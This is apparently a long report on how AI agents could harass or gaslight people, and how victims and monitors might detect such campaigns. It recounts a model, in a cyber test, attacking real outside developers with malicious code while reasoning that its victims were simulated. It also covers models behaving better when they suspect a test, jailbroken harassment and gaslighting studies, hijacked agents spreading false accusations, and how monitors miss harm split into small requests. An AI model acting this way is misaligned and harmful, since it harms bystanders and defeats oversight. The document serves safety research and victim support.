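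AISI was also slow to notice, although it ran the agents and held their logs. The behaviour took place between 25 and 28 July, but AISI discovered it only on the 28th, when its security team saw unusual data leaving a test system. It then contained the behaviour within about an hour. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the agents in real time. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI has since scanned around 40,000 transcripts of older tests for similar behaviour.

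AISI accepts that its choices partly enabled the attack. But the faulty instructions can't fully explain it, because in some runs an agent behaved this way even when it had what it needed to solve the challenge properly.

Anthropic had a comparable failure in one of its own tests. Bot Mutiny reports that a Claude model sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved homicide through their public form. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting this "unacceptable". In that time, a false tip that named somebody could do a lot of damage, as the police questioning about the pastor in Pankow did.

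### Replaying the attack

On 23 October 2026, AISI and Anthropic each published an analysis of the attack on the maintainers. Both had saved the agent's transcript, so they could restart the agent from a chosen point, change something and see what it did next. They simulated the internet this time.

When Anthropic replayed the transcript from early points, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time. The rate fell to 13% when Anthropic edited the model's earlier reasoning to include the thought that its actions might harm real people. In replays from the middle or late part of the transcript, when the attack was already under way, Mythos 5 gave up on its own 2% of the time. That rose to 5% when Anthropic edited the transcript to show that the model was dealing with real developers. Anthropic suggests that a kind of "momentum" explains why the model rarely stopped.

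AISI's experiment is part of a longer report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). A long task produces more text than a model can process at once, so the software periodically condenses the work so far into a summary, from which the agent continues. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. They removed words such as "persona", which wrongly described real people as part of the exercise. They then added up to 16 clarifications suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real human unrelated to the test and that the agent was on the real internet.

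The clarifications made no difference to the attack. With all 16 in place, Mythos 5 continued it in all 25 replays. A replay counted as continued if the model prepared, attempted or completed a harmful action.

The researchers next added an instruction to the summary, in capitals, not to attack. Mythos 5 continued the attack in 3 of 25 replays. Järviniemi and colleagues are rightly worried by those three, but the explicit prohibition still worked far better than information about the victim did. Operators would normally write such a prohibition, but an operator running a deliberate campaign has no reason to.

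Anthropic's drop from 83% to 13% seems hard to reconcile with the lack of change in AISI's results. Timing probably explains part of the difference, since AISI intervened when the malicious code was ready, and Anthropic's late edits also had almost no effect. The edits also differed in content, with AISI supplying facts about the maintainer and Anthropic inserting a worry about harm into the model's own reasoning. Nobody has separated the effect of timing from the effect of content.

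If the result carries over from hacking to harassment, an agent that had already started might not stop when its target wrote back to say that she was real and suffering. Whether it carries over is very uncertain, because AISI says its findings concern cybersecurity challenges and may not generalise.

### What the model said when asked

Järviniemi and colleagues also paused the task and questioned the model. After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 more often than not answered that the attack was outside the rules and would harm a real person. When the researchers let it resume the task from the same summary, it still carried out the attack.

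Five other models, from Anthropic and OpenAI, showed the same gap between answers and behaviour, though its size depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of the gap in just Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

This is a problem for anyone who wants a low-effort way to test models for harassment. The obvious method is to describe a situation and ask the model whether it would go along with it, and Mythos 5 would have done fairly well on such a test.

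Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for claiming that the maintainer was simulated. The project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, which the model cited as a sign that the maintainer was a bot, though many human programmers keep such a file. It sometimes cited the 2026 date, although the year was in fact 2026. It also argued that no responsible exercise would rely on attacking a stranger, so the maintainer had to be part of the exercise.

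The researchers listed 15 kinds of invalid argument, all of which supported the conclusion that the maintainer was fake. They call this "motivated reasoning". Random mistakes should sometimes have supported the opposite conclusion. Mythos 5 also made more of these errors than less capable Anthropic models did, so lack of ability doesn't explain them. The researchers suspect that training rewarded models for reaching conclusions that let them finish the task, but can't confirm this because they had no access to the training process.

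The models often attacked without giving a justification. Explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems appeared in only 11% to 57% of the replays in which a model attacked, depending on the model.

### Newer models and the problem of knowing it's a test

To find out whether the incident was a fluke, AISI built 100 simulated hacking challenges and tested eight models on each one several times. Each challenge named a permitted target and began with a record of failed attempts. The researchers checked whether the model would go after an outsider instead, for example by inventing an identity, influencing a human reviewer or trying to deliver malicious code.

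| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason it gave when it held back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | outside the rules or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | outside the rules or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | outside the rules or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | outside the rules or harmful |
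| Opus 5.5 | 0% | outside the rules or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored zero in the table, but for different reasons. GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it saw practical barriers, so it might have attacked if attacking had been easier. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be wrong or forbidden. Opus 4.8's score is probably too low, because it often ran out of room before the test ended. Even so, it created a fake identity in 27% of its runs, and creating one is closer to harassment than sending malicious code is.

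Anthropic's newer models look much better here and also did better in Anthropic's own replays. According to Bot Mutiny, none of the newer models Anthropic tried started the attack in more than 13% of cases. But the newer models are also better at noticing that they are being tested. In AISI's simulated challenges, Mythos 5 considered that it might be in a test of its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as intended, in only 2% of runs. Its successors did so far more often. A model that behaves well because it suspects a test may behave differently in somebody's inbox, and AISI can't say how much of the improvement comes from this.

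In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra correctly wrote in its reasoning that its results were fabricated, and it may have attacked more freely because of this. AISI points out that the attacks still broke the rules of the task.

Models also sometimes mistake real work for a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues note that OpenAI has reported signs of this in 0.76% of its internal traffic. At that rate, a company whose agents do thousands of tasks a day would see several dozen cases daily.

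Models that recognise tests are a growing problem for evaluators. Anthropic examines its models' internal workings for signs that they are treating a situation as a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that Anthropic linked this awareness to an actual choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic hardly estimates how the awareness changes the model's behaviour, or even in which direction. Without such an estimate, a reader can't tell how far to discount a good score.

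### When harassment is the task

Mythos 5 pressed the maintainer as a means to something else. Other researchers have asked models to abuse or manipulate somebody outright.

*Echoes of Human Malice in Agents* (2025) set up conversations of several turns between an AI agent playing a harasser and another playing the victim, since real harassment seldom consists of a single insult. The researchers used Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and tried several ways of weakening their safeguards. Attacks on Llama succeeded roughly 57% to 64% of the time without extra training on harassing material and about 96% of the time with it. Gemini produced harassment in about 98% of cases even before the extra training. After that training, both models refused only 1% to 2% of the time.

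Both models are now old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones. The comparison between them remains more useful. In this test the closed model, which stays on its company's servers, did worse than the one that anybody can download and retrain, although people often assume that closed models are harder to misuse.

The harassment was mostly crude, most often insults and angry outbursts. That would suit somebody who wants to flood a target with abuse, as Florence's strangers did. It is less relevant to a hidden campaign, which an insult would expose.

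*Can a Large Language Model be a Gaslighter?* (2024) tested whether language models can be made to gaslight a person. The researchers had models write gaslighting plans and then conversations that carried them out. They trained three open-weight models on the conversations, and all three produced gaslighting responses. Prompting alone could also make models gaslight. The researchers then used their data to train the models against gaslighting, which strengthened the models' safeguards by about 12%.

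The most useful finding from this research is that a model can pass a general test of harmfulness and still gaslight someone. General tests consist mostly of requests for things that are dangerous on their face, such as instructions for a weapon. A remark like "Don't worry, you've always been forgetful" is harmful only if it is false, or if the speaker has said something similar every day for a month, and a filter that reads one message can't detect either.

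However, the study's definition of gaslighting is narrower than Sweet's or Klein's. In their accounts, the gaslighter has a bond with the target and often arranges events as well as commenting on them. The models in this study could only produce text, and scoring that text doesn't show whether somebody would believe a chatbot that told them they were losing their memory.

### What a developer tested in 2026

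Companies that develop models run their own misuse tests before a release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, reports several that overlap with this subject. In multi-turn conversations, Opus 5.5 did worse than its predecessor, Opus 5, on influence operations and on tracking and surveillance, which a stalker needs to do first.

Anthropic also tested Opus 5.5 as an agent that wrote code and operated a computer, without the extra safeguards it applies in normal use. Of the models compared, Opus 5.5 refused the smallest share of malicious requests and helped with the largest share of legitimate security work. The two results are probably connected, because a model that is less likely to refuse a security researcher will often be less likely to refuse a criminal too.

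Anthropic also tested how well a version of Opus 5.5 with reduced safety training could plan and run a simulated covert influence campaign. Because of the reduced training, the result measures ability, not willingness. This version was more capable than Opus 5 and slightly less capable than Mythos 5.1. An influence campaign is propaganda, but it takes some of the same skills as targeting an individual, such as keeping several false identities consistent. The influence campaign may even be harder, since a campaign against one person may need to convince only that person's manager.

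These results seem at odds with ChatGPT's refusal to plan the campaign against Sanae Takaichi. A single overt request is a fairly easy test, though, because an agent may instead face a hundred small requests that each look like ordinary correspondence.

### Agents that passed on a lie

An attacker may be able to use someone else's agent. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira and colleagues tested whether strangers could misuse agents they didn't own, and two of the cases concern impersonation and false accusation.

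In one test, a researcher posed as an agent's owner in a group chat by using the owner's name. The agent noticed that the name belonged to a different account. When the researcher tried again in a new private conversation, the agent didn't carry over the information that had exposed the impostor. It accepted the false owner and followed instructions that damaged its own files and gave away control.

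In the other case, someone posing as an agent's owner asked it to spread a fabricated warning about a named person. The agent sent the accusation to its contacts.

This second case is closer to a destabilization campaign than most of the results above, even though the agent had no hostile purpose. The recipients already dealt with the agent that sent the warning. The agent's owner would have been as surprised as anyone. He might have had to explain to the accused person why his assistant had written the warning, and his denial would have sounded weak.

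In these tests, from early 2026, researchers tried hard to make a handful of agents misbehave. The results show that such behavior is possible, but not how often it would occur. A stronger model might check the account behind the name every time, but it might also write a more convincing accusation when it failed to check.

### Could somebody induce a delusion on purpose?

ChatGPT allegedly encouraged delusions in Jane Doe's former boyfriend, though nobody intended it to. In *Manipulating Minds* (2025), the research organisation RAND asked whether a hostile state or other attacker could deliberately induce such delusions as a weapon.

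RAND describes a loop in which the chatbot and the user amplify each other. The user voices an odd belief, the chatbot agrees, and the user returns with a stronger version, which the chatbot also accepts. An attacker would therefore have to control or influence a chatbot that the target already confides in, and keep the conversation going long enough for the belief to strengthen.

That requirement is hard to meet, though it would be easiest for somebody who sets up the target's software, such as the husband who runs a household agent. A stranger would first have to win the target's trust, and people who are prone to psychosis are hard to identify from outside. RAND assessed a possible threat and did not run an experiment. No experiment could settle the question directly, because no ethics committee would let researchers try to make healthy people psychotic.

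The opposite approach may be a more realistic danger. An attacker could feed delusions to somebody who already resents the target, as Doe's former boyfriend resented her, and rely on that person to harass the target.

### Simulated victims

In the harassment benchmark, a language model played the victim. In both sets of replays of the UK attack, software simulated the maintainers and the internet. Simulated victims don't stop sleeping, lose friends or ask relatives whether they seem all right. They also don't block the account, as many real people would after a couple of insults. The tests may therefore overstate how long an agent could keep a target's attention and miss most of the effects on the target if it did.

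Language models also did much of the grading. AISI used Opus 5 both to run its simulations and to classify the results, and Anthropic says it couldn't fully check its classifiers by hand. In both groups' replay comparisons, the other models continued from Mythos 5's earlier work, so they might have behaved differently if they had started the task themselves.

The tests are also much shorter than human harassment campaigns. AISI's replays of the incident lasted up to 50 turns, and it allowed up to 200 in longer simulations. The Stasi worked against the peace group in Pankow for more than five years, and Florence harassed the professor for about seven. A model that behaves badly for 200 turns might return to its trained behavior after 5,000, or lose track of what its invented customers had complained about. It might equally get worse, if Anthropic is right about momentum.

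The tests counted refusals, insults and attempted attacks, but none measured harm to a person. The counts can mislead because a target might delete many insults unread, while one believable letter to her employer could get her fired. Clinical studies like the one by Marheinecke and colleagues do measure harm, but only in people who were harmed by others decades earlier.

None of these tests gave an agent access to a person's calendar and messages and asked it to move their appointments, cancel their dinners and answer their friends. This gap would be easier to fill, since researchers could run such a test with an invented household and no real victim. The test would not show whether a real person would come to doubt their memory, but it would show which models comply with the request and how many weeks they can continue.

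## How a target or a helper can recognise a campaign

A woman who says that people are moving her appointments, impersonating her friends and lying to her employer may be describing a real campaign, but people with persecutory delusions, which are fixed false beliefs that others mean to harm them, often make the same complaints. An AI agent could make a real campaign harder to tell apart from a delusion. If it attacked her using thirty false identities, she would sincerely report that thirty people were after her, and many clinicians would take that as a sign of illness.

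### Complaints about groups of stalkers

Sheridan and James (2015), in *Complaints of group-stalking (‘gang-stalking’)*, put an anonymous questionnaire online for people who considered themselves victims of stalking. The experiences of 1,040 respondents met research definitions of stalking, and 128 of these respondents blamed an organised group. The researchers compared them with 128 randomly chosen respondents who reported a single stalker. They judged all 128 complaints about groups likely to be delusional, but only five (3.9%) of the others. The people who complained of groups also had more symptoms of depression and trauma, and more trouble at work and in their social lives.

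Because the questionnaire was anonymous, the researchers had to judge people by what they wrote and couldn't examine anyone's phone or ring a neighbour. It is also a little suspicious that they judged all 128 complaints against organised groups to be delusional. Blaming a group may have been enough to make a complaint look delusional, in which case the researchers could hardly have identified a genuine one.

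Other researchers have been more cautious about the label "delusional". *Haunted people syndrome revisited* (2020), which reanalysed the survey, put the word in quotation marks. Harper, in *Realising the Potential of General Population Research*, cites studies showing that beliefs psychiatrists consider delusional are not rare in the general population, so a strange belief alone is weak evidence of illness. There are also real cases. Researchers usually define group stalking as three or more people acting with a shared purpose, which fits what eBay's security team did to the Steiners. If the couple had written in a questionnaire that a large company was sending them cockroaches and a bloody pig mask, a reader could easily have judged them delusional.

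Most of the 128 were probably deluded, though. *The Phenomenology of Group Stalking (‘Gang-Stalking’)* (Sheridan, James and Roth, 2020) analysed 50 accounts that people had published online and compared them with the earlier answers. Twenty of the 50 described mind control or being remotely controlled, a similar rate to the earlier respondents. But 19 of the 50 complained of hacking, 17 of slander and 17 of people secretly entering their homes. Simone's ex-husband broke into her accounts, and the Stasi both slandered people and entered their flats. A helper can reasonably dismiss a claim about mind control without investigating it, but would need to check a claim about a hacked mailbox.

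The supposed motive doesn't separate the two groups either. According to *Linguistic Analysis of Online Communication About a Novel Persecutory Belief System (Gangstalking)*, people with this belief often think their persecutors want them to look mentally ill so that nobody will believe them. Simone's ex-husband wanted much the same. *Social Semiotics of Gangstalking Evidence Videos on YouTube* observes that people with the belief struggle to prove the harassment because each act seems ordinary on its own, as a moved appointment does.

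Whether the person can name a culprit is a more useful difference. Twenty of the 50 online accounts gave a reason for the persecution, and none of those twenty blamed a named person. Someone whose former partner is abusing her can usually name him. This difference would help less if a stranger were using an agent to hide their identity.

Sheridan and colleagues estimate that about 0.66% of women and 0.17% of men in Western countries have felt stalked by a group at some point. The estimate is rough, and the percentages they start from would give nearly 1% for women. Proven group campaigns are far rarer, so a doctor who assumes that a patient reporting one is delusional will usually be right. But that assumption will become less reliable if agents let one person do the work of a group.

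### Victims whom nobody believes

The opposite mistake is to treat a real victim as ill. For *Navigating Traumatic Stress Reactions During Computer Security Interventions* (2024), Ramjit, Dolci and colleagues interviewed 11 consultants at three American clinics that check the devices of people abused by a partner, and analysed transcripts of 18 sessions at one clinic. They cite research showing that police and judges are especially likely to dismiss survivors' valid worries about technology. One consultant tried hard to show clients that they weren't crazy, because they were so often told that they were. *Victims' voices* (2017), based on comments from people who had been cyberstalked, also describes the response to victims as inadequate. These interviews and comments can't show how often officials disbelieve a real victim.

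Being disbelieved can make someone behave in ways that look like illness. In one session, a client avoided saying whether her abuser had ever handled her phone. The researchers thought she might have feared that the consultant would dismiss her if she said no. A doctor or police officer could easily have mistaken her evasiveness for paranoia.

A victim may also be right about the abuse but wrong about the method. Abusers often exaggerate their technical skill to frighten people, and some use one or two true details to support a claim that they "see everything". A woman may then report that her former husband hacks every phone she buys, which is very unlikely. He may know the password to the account she signs in to on each new phone. If a police officer rejects her whole complaint because of the hacking claim, nobody will check whether he has access to that account.

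Two of the 18 sessions involved clients who had severe trouble telling reality from conspiracy or paranoia. The consultants couldn't always rule out a technical cause, because they lacked tools to detect the most advanced spyware. One said of a client's theory, "I don't want to say it's not possible". The mental health specialists on Ramjit's team recommend acknowledging what the client has been through without endorsing her explanation. For example, a consultant can say how hard it must be to avoid using your own phone without agreeing that somebody has hacked it. The specialists also suggest that consultants decide whether to continue based on whether there are concrete problems the clinic can work on, rather than on how plausible the story sounds. Family and friends could sensibly do the same.

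### What account records can prove

Many services have a page that lists the devices that have logged in to an account. Daffalla, Bohuk and colleagues (2023), in *Account Security Interfaces*, studied how 22 survivors and their consultants used these pages, drawing on 28 transcripts from the Clinic to End Tech Abuse in New York. Sometimes the answer was clear, as when one client saw that a phone had logged in from her abuser's home country.

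More often, the pages confused people. One client worried about a second iPhone on the list, but it was probably her old one, switched off in a box. Another saw two Macs, and the consultant explained that one computer can appear twice if its owner uses two browsers. A third found an iPad in a city she didn't know and wondered if it was one she had bought refurbished. An unfamiliar entry is a reason to look further, not proof of a break-in. In a shared home, even a familiar entry doesn't rule out unauthorised access, since anyone there might have used the laptop.

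A login list that shows nothing suspicious doesn't prove that an account is safe. Daffalla's team tested Google, Apple, Facebook and WhatsApp, and found that an intruder without much technical skill could hide a login from each service's lists or give it false details. The team reported the problem to the companies. *Inconsistent, Incomplete, and Insecure*, a later survey by Bhattacharya, Daffalla and colleagues, covered 100 popular services. Twenty-nine offered no record of access, and ten more gave too little information to reveal a second device. The other 61 described the device or its location, but 41 of them could be made to display false information.

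The survey also found false alarms. Shopify sent the researchers five emails about logins from new devices, although they had used only two devices. Somebody who already felt watched could mistake those emails for signs of an attack.

Recovery details are the phone number or email address a service uses to let a locked-out user back in. One client found her husband's phone number among hers. He might have been able to use it to get into her account, but it didn't show that he had, because he could have entered it years earlier when he helped her set up the account. A recent change that she didn't make would be much better evidence, especially if the service recorded the date.

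A forwarding rule, which automatically sends copies of incoming email to another address, is one of the more useful things to find. It shows where the copies go, and it usually keeps working after the account owner changes her password. But she may have created it herself for an old job and forgotten it, and an unfamiliar address doesn't show who reads the mail.

If a friend denies sending a message, the sender's full number or address is better evidence than the displayed name, which anyone can copy. If the address isn't the friend's, somebody has probably impersonated them. If the address is the friend's, they can check the account's sent messages and its list of devices. A message missing from the sent folder may still have come from the account, because an intruder or the friend could have deleted it.

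The weakest sign is trouble that seems to follow private conversations. Most people have many private conversations a week and some bad luck, so the two will often coincide. People can also connect events wrongly in hindsight. In 17 of the 50 online accounts that Sheridan's team studied, the writers had reinterpreted old events as part of the persecution. A diary is more useful if the target records private conversations before she knows what will follow, including those that nothing follows. Even a real leak may have a simple source, such as a talkative friend.

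Several compromised accounts don't prove a personal campaign either. *The 2026 ITRC Trends in Identity Report* (Identity Theft Resource Center, 2026) found that one theft often leads to more. Among people with a single incident, 18% had lost control of an account, compared with 80% of those with four or more. The most common pairing, which 178 people had experienced, was a stolen account and unauthorised access to a device. A thief after money could cause both without knowing anything about the victim.

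### What the device clinics find

Researchers in New York pioneered clinics that examine abuse victims' devices. They saw 44 clients, 43 of them women, who brought 105 devices. All but one of the clients had left their abuser. The clinics' consultants asked about the relationship and who paid for each phone, scanned phones and tablets for dangerous apps, and checked account settings by hand.

The consultants found a security problem that might explain the abuse for 23 of the 44 clients. Fourteen had passwords that the abuser knew or could guess, and 12 had accounts linked to the abuser's device or to one they didn't recognise. Four were on a phone plan that the abuser shared or paid for. Only three had possible spyware, but this may be an undercount because many clients had replaced or reset their phones after leaving. The consultants usually couldn't prove that the abuser had exploited the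 problem they found.

The researchers found nothing for 19 clients, and many of them left visibly relieved. This is some evidence that people who come to a clinic aren't generally attached to the idea of being hacked. Two other clients were not reassured, and the researchers couldn't explain their experiences, even after consulting outside experts.

The questions about passwords and phone plans were often more useful than the software scan. The scan flagged 79 apps, of which 18 were plainly harmless. The other 61 were dual-use apps, such as phone finders, and the clients recognised all but one of them.

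Such clinics remain small. The Madison Tech Clinic in Wisconsin has given 168 consultations since 2021, working with 23 organisations across 17 counties. The New York clinic had received more than 400 referrals by 2023. *Towards On-Device Evidence Gathering for Intimate Partner Infiltration* (2025) lists obstacles to growth, including few appointments, the cost of training skilled staff, and distance for people in rural areas. Most clinics also depend on referrals from domestic violence services, so a man harassed by a former business partner may have no similar service to turn to.

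### Three events and four explanations

The table lists three events from the invented example of the woman whose calendar was wrong, and what she or a helper might expect to find under each explanation.

| Event | Fault | Forgetting | Someone with access | Delusion | Record to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her calendar shows Thursday, but the dentist expected her on Tuesday | Other entries have moved too, or the dentist's system sent the wrong date | She typed Thursday when she booked | The entry changed later, at a time when she wasn't using the calendar | The entry never changed, but no record can persuade her of that | The dentist's first confirmation, and the calendar's change history if it has one |
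| Her friend denies cancelling dinner | An old message arrived late | The friend wrote it and forgot, or she misread the date | The sender's address isn't the friend's, or the friend's account has an unexplained login | Her phone contains no such message, or an ordinary one that she reads as a threat | Both phones side by side, with full sender details and times |
| A customer complains to her employer | The customer confused her with a colleague | The customer did meet her, and colleagues remember the meeting | No such customer exists, and the complaint contains details from her private diary | The employer received no complaint, or a routine one that she takes as part of a plot | The complaint with its sender's address, customer records and her work diary |

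The helper should start with the message. Two people can compare phones in a few minutes, and a sender's address that closely copies the friend's is hard to explain innocently. Forgetting could explain the appointment, and possibly the complaint if she had a bad day at work, but not a forged message on her phone.

The complaint is harder to investigate because her employer holds the evidence. A manager who receives one can help by checking that the customer exists before asking the employee about problems at home. Someone who knows where she works can also invent a complaint without access to her accounts.

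Delusion is the hardest explanation to test with records, because someone can be deluded about events that really happened. She may have missed the appointment through a software fault and concluded that her neighbours arranged it. Her response to good evidence therefore matters most. If the dentist's confirmation shows that she made a mistake and she accepts that she did, delusion is less likely. If each answer only makes her suspect more people, a doctor should see her, though a helper shouldn't try to diagnose her.

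The explanations can overlap. A woman with a psychotic illness may also have an abusive former husband, and someone may forget one appointment in the same week that an intruder moves another. Proof that one message was forged doesn't show that the same person caused everything else.

### Checking without making things worse

If a message seems wrong, the safest response is to contact the supposed sender another way. The woman could call her friend on a number she already had, or ask in person. She shouldn't reply to the message or use a number it contains, since that may lead back to the impostor. The same applies to a call supposedly from an immigration officer or a bank.

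A target should save evidence before changing any settings. Screenshots should show the full address, date and time, and she should keep the original message too, since anyone can edit a picture. Some records don't last long, and Google kept its lists of devices and security events for only 28 days when Daffalla's team studied them. She should store copies where the suspected person can't find and delete them. If that person may be watching her phone, she should look for help on a device he has never handled or signed in to.

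If she immediately signs out every unfamiliar device, the person using them will learn that she knows, and a controlling partner who loses access may become violent. The New York clinic's consultants encourage clients to make a safety plan with a social worker or case manager who knows the history. That person can help decide when to lock him out and where she will be when it happens. If she is in immediate danger, she should call the emergency services instead.

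Locking an intruder out may also be harder than it looks. In *Maybe there’s only one passkey?* (Daffalla, Myers and colleagues, 2026), 31 people tried to secure an account that an intruder had entered. The intruder had added a passkey, a login key that is stored on a device and works without a password. All the participants had university degrees, and seven were consultants from the New York clinic, but none of them fully secured the account without help. Some thought that a new password would cancel the passkey. Many who used Google's security checkup believed they had finished, although the checkup didn't cover passkeys. To shut out the intruder, they had to remove the passkey, change the password and end any open sessions.

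Few people know enough about both abuse and technology. In McMaster University's *Stalked online, ignored offline*, a researcher said workers at Ontario's gender-based violence services were "learning on the fly" how to turn off surveillance and separate accounts. Ideally, a victim should have an advocate plan for her safety while a clinic checks her devices. She should also tell more than one person, since a confidant may turn out to be the stalker, as happened in Southampton.

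A chatbot is a poor substitute for either of them. *When Technically Plausible Advice Is Unsafe* (2026), which examined advice from web searches, Reddit and chatbots, warns that technically correct advice may not be safe for someone facing abuse. "Change all your passwords now" is good advice after an ordinary hack, but it could be dangerous for a woman whose husband checks her phone every evening. He might also read her conversation with the chatbot if he can get into her account.

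A chatbot also can't check events with outside sources, for example by phoning the target's dentist. If she asks whether five strange events are connected, it may just agree, as ChatGPT allegedly did with Jane Doe's former boyfriend. False confirmation can be dangerous. Sheridan and colleagues cite a study of four men who believed that groups were stalking them and who together killed 28 people, though such violence appears to be rare. A target can reasonably use a chatbot to find a device setting or organise notes, but not to decide who is responsible.

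### Could a target tell that an agent was involved?

An agent might reply within seconds, write at all hours and run many accounts at once. It might also mention a small detail from months earlier.

Anyone could see from MJ Rathbun's GitHub record that it was active around the clock, which helped to show that it was an agent. Timing is much weaker evidence for a target, who sees only the messages that reach her. Five messages at four in the morning could come from an agent, a scheduling tool or a person who is awake at that hour.

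People who believe that groups are stalking them also describe their stalkers as fast and constantly active. In one of the 50 online accounts, the harassment was "non-stop, round the clock". Another writer believed that the stalkers had changed a new website password before the confirmation email arrived, and concluded that they were "That Quick and That Proficient". A mistyped password would explain this just as well. A helper who treated speed as proof of an AI agent would confirm many such beliefs.

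Detailed replies that arrive within seconds for several days without a break would be better evidence, but they would show only that software, or a team working in shifts, was answering. An ordinary chatbot like Florence's could do the same, and the replies wouldn't show who had set it up. The target doesn't need to settle this before she compares phones with her friend or saves the messages. If the agent uses a company's model, that company may be able to see a pattern that she can't.

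## What monitoring of AI agents could catch

What monitoring can catch depends first on who does the monitoring. Suppose an agent cancels a dinner by writing to a woman in her friend's name. The woman sees a friendly message, the mail service sees an account send it, and the company that hosts the model may have received the instruction to write it. Only the operator is sure to know everything that happened.

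### Who sees what

| Observer | What they see | What they usually miss |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's software | The action log, with everything the agent read, wrote and did | What the operator does outside the software |
| The provider | The text that goes to its model, and the model's answers | Work the agent sends to another company's model |
| Mail services, calendars and social networks | Accounts, logins, recipients, times and complaints | The operator's instructions |
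| The target | A missed appointment or a friend who has turned cold | Almost everything that came before |

An agent's action log is the best record of what it did, but the operator usually holds the log and can delete it. The log also helps only if somebody reads it, as the UK AI Security Institute found when its own agents targeted outsiders.

The model's provider has the next best view, because the model has to receive any information it acts on. The agent's software normally sends the model the operator's instructions, the agent's notes from earlier sessions and the message it must answer.

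Monitoring an agent can reveal impersonation that the people it talks to may miss, as in a case described in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). People linked to an Iranian opposition group used a shared agent running on Anthropic's model Claude to impersonate a real activist. The agent read about 8,400 of his Telegram posts to copy his style, then held live political conversations with his contacts. As far as Anthropic knows, none of them realised they were talking to an AI-assisted account. The contacts saw only messages that sounded like him, but Anthropic could see an instruction in Persian telling the agent that it was now that person.

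The group wanted to spread its politics, and nothing in Anthropic's account suggests it wanted to unsettle the activist or his friends. But the Stasi's quieter campaigns needed somebody the target already trusted, and here an agent apparently passed for such a person. It isn't clear how well the contacts knew the activist, or whether any of them tried to check.

### One message, one session, five weeks

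A hypothetical example shows why it matters how long a period a monitor covers. Over five weeks, an agent runs four errands for its owner: it moves a dentist's appointment, writes a short note cancelling a dinner, drafts a customer's complaint about an employee who seemed confused, and lists the people who email a certain woman most often.

A monitor that checks one message at a time would probably pass all four of these, since people often cancel dinners. A monitor that reads a whole session (one task from start to finish) might detect that the agent signed somebody else's name to the note cancelling dinner, but assistants often sign for their employers.

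A monitor can see the pattern only by reviewing several weeks of the account's activity and grouping the errands by the person they concern. The appointment was the woman's, the dinner was with her, and she is the employee in the complaint. She requested none of these errands, and two of the messages went out under other people's names.

To group actions this way, a provider's software would have to identify the people each action affects and work out that "my ex", an email address and a first name all refer to the same woman. It would then record what the agent did to her and in whose name, and look for accounts where one person repeatedly suffers small losses. Counting how often a person comes up wouldn't work, because a household agent deals with the same spouse and children every day.

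Each step can go wrong. Two women may share a name, or the agent may know the target only as "the tenant in flat 4". The software also has to recognise a loss, and a moved appointment is a loss only if the woman didn't want it moved.

Always-on agents make the middle level harder to define. In September 2026, OpenAI added an appendix to its GPT-6 Astra system card about "dots", which it describes as always-on agents built to handle everything (OpenAI, 2026). An agent that never stops has no obvious end to a session, so a monitor has to choose how far back to look.

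### Tests on harm split into small requests

Researchers have tested monitors on harmful tasks split into innocent-looking pieces, though mostly for hacking and similar misuse. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) built about 6,200 transcripts of agents at work for *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*. In 582 of them, a user split a harmful goal into three to thirteen smaller requests, usually about seven.

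Each monitor could wrongly flag up to 10% of the innocent transcripts. A monitor that judged only the agent's current message caught 78% of the harmful transcripts, and one that could read the whole conversation so far caught about 95%. However, each harmful transcript contained a complete plan, while a campaign may spread its plan over months of unrelated sessions.

The researchers also checked when each monitor raised its first alarm. They counted an alarm as well timed if it came after the agent first committed to something harmful and before the agent completed the goal. The best monitor's first alarm was well timed in only half of the split-up attacks. Nearly all the badly timed alarms came too early, often at a preparatory step that was harmless in itself.

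Pramod and colleagues treat a late alarm as a failure because, for example, nobody can recall stolen data. It would matter less in a slow campaign, because a provider that notices a forty-week campaign in the third week can still prevent most of it. Early alarms are the bigger worry, because the early steps of a campaign look exactly like somebody organising a diary.

A monitor that judged the overall purpose of requests did barely better than chance at detecting agents that an outsider had hijacked, for instance through an instruction hidden in an email. When the researchers told it to judge the agent's current action instead, it separated hijacked runs from innocent ones almost perfectly. This matters when a target's own assistant has been tricked into spreading a lie, as happened in tests by Shapira and colleagues, because the target has asked for nothing wrong.

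These transcripts are synthetic, and one model wrote nearly all of them. Pramod and colleagues warn that good scores on them don't show how a monitor would perform against someone trying to evade it.

A monitor can also compare requests across accounts. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, studied hacking tasks that a controlling program had split among many accounts. Their system scores how suspicious each request is, then groups it with requests of similar meaning from any account. When a group contains enough mildly suspicious requests, a language model reads the most suspicious ones together and decides whether they belong to one attack. Most requests never reach that last step, so about 99% of traffic is barely delayed.

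With 100 innocent conversations for every harmful one, the system caught 65.8% of the attacks and wrongly refused something in 1.47% of the innocent conversations. An ordinary monitor with the same rate of wrongful refusals caught 55%. The system's advantage was larger with only ten innocent conversations for every harmful one, and real traffic would contain far more innocent conversations per harmful one than either test. Brown and colleagues say their method helps but doesn't solve the problem.

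Their grouping would also need to change for this subject. The pieces of one hacking job resemble each other, but a dentist's appointment looks like any other dental appointment and is connected to the complaint only through the woman. No result here shows how well grouping by person would work.

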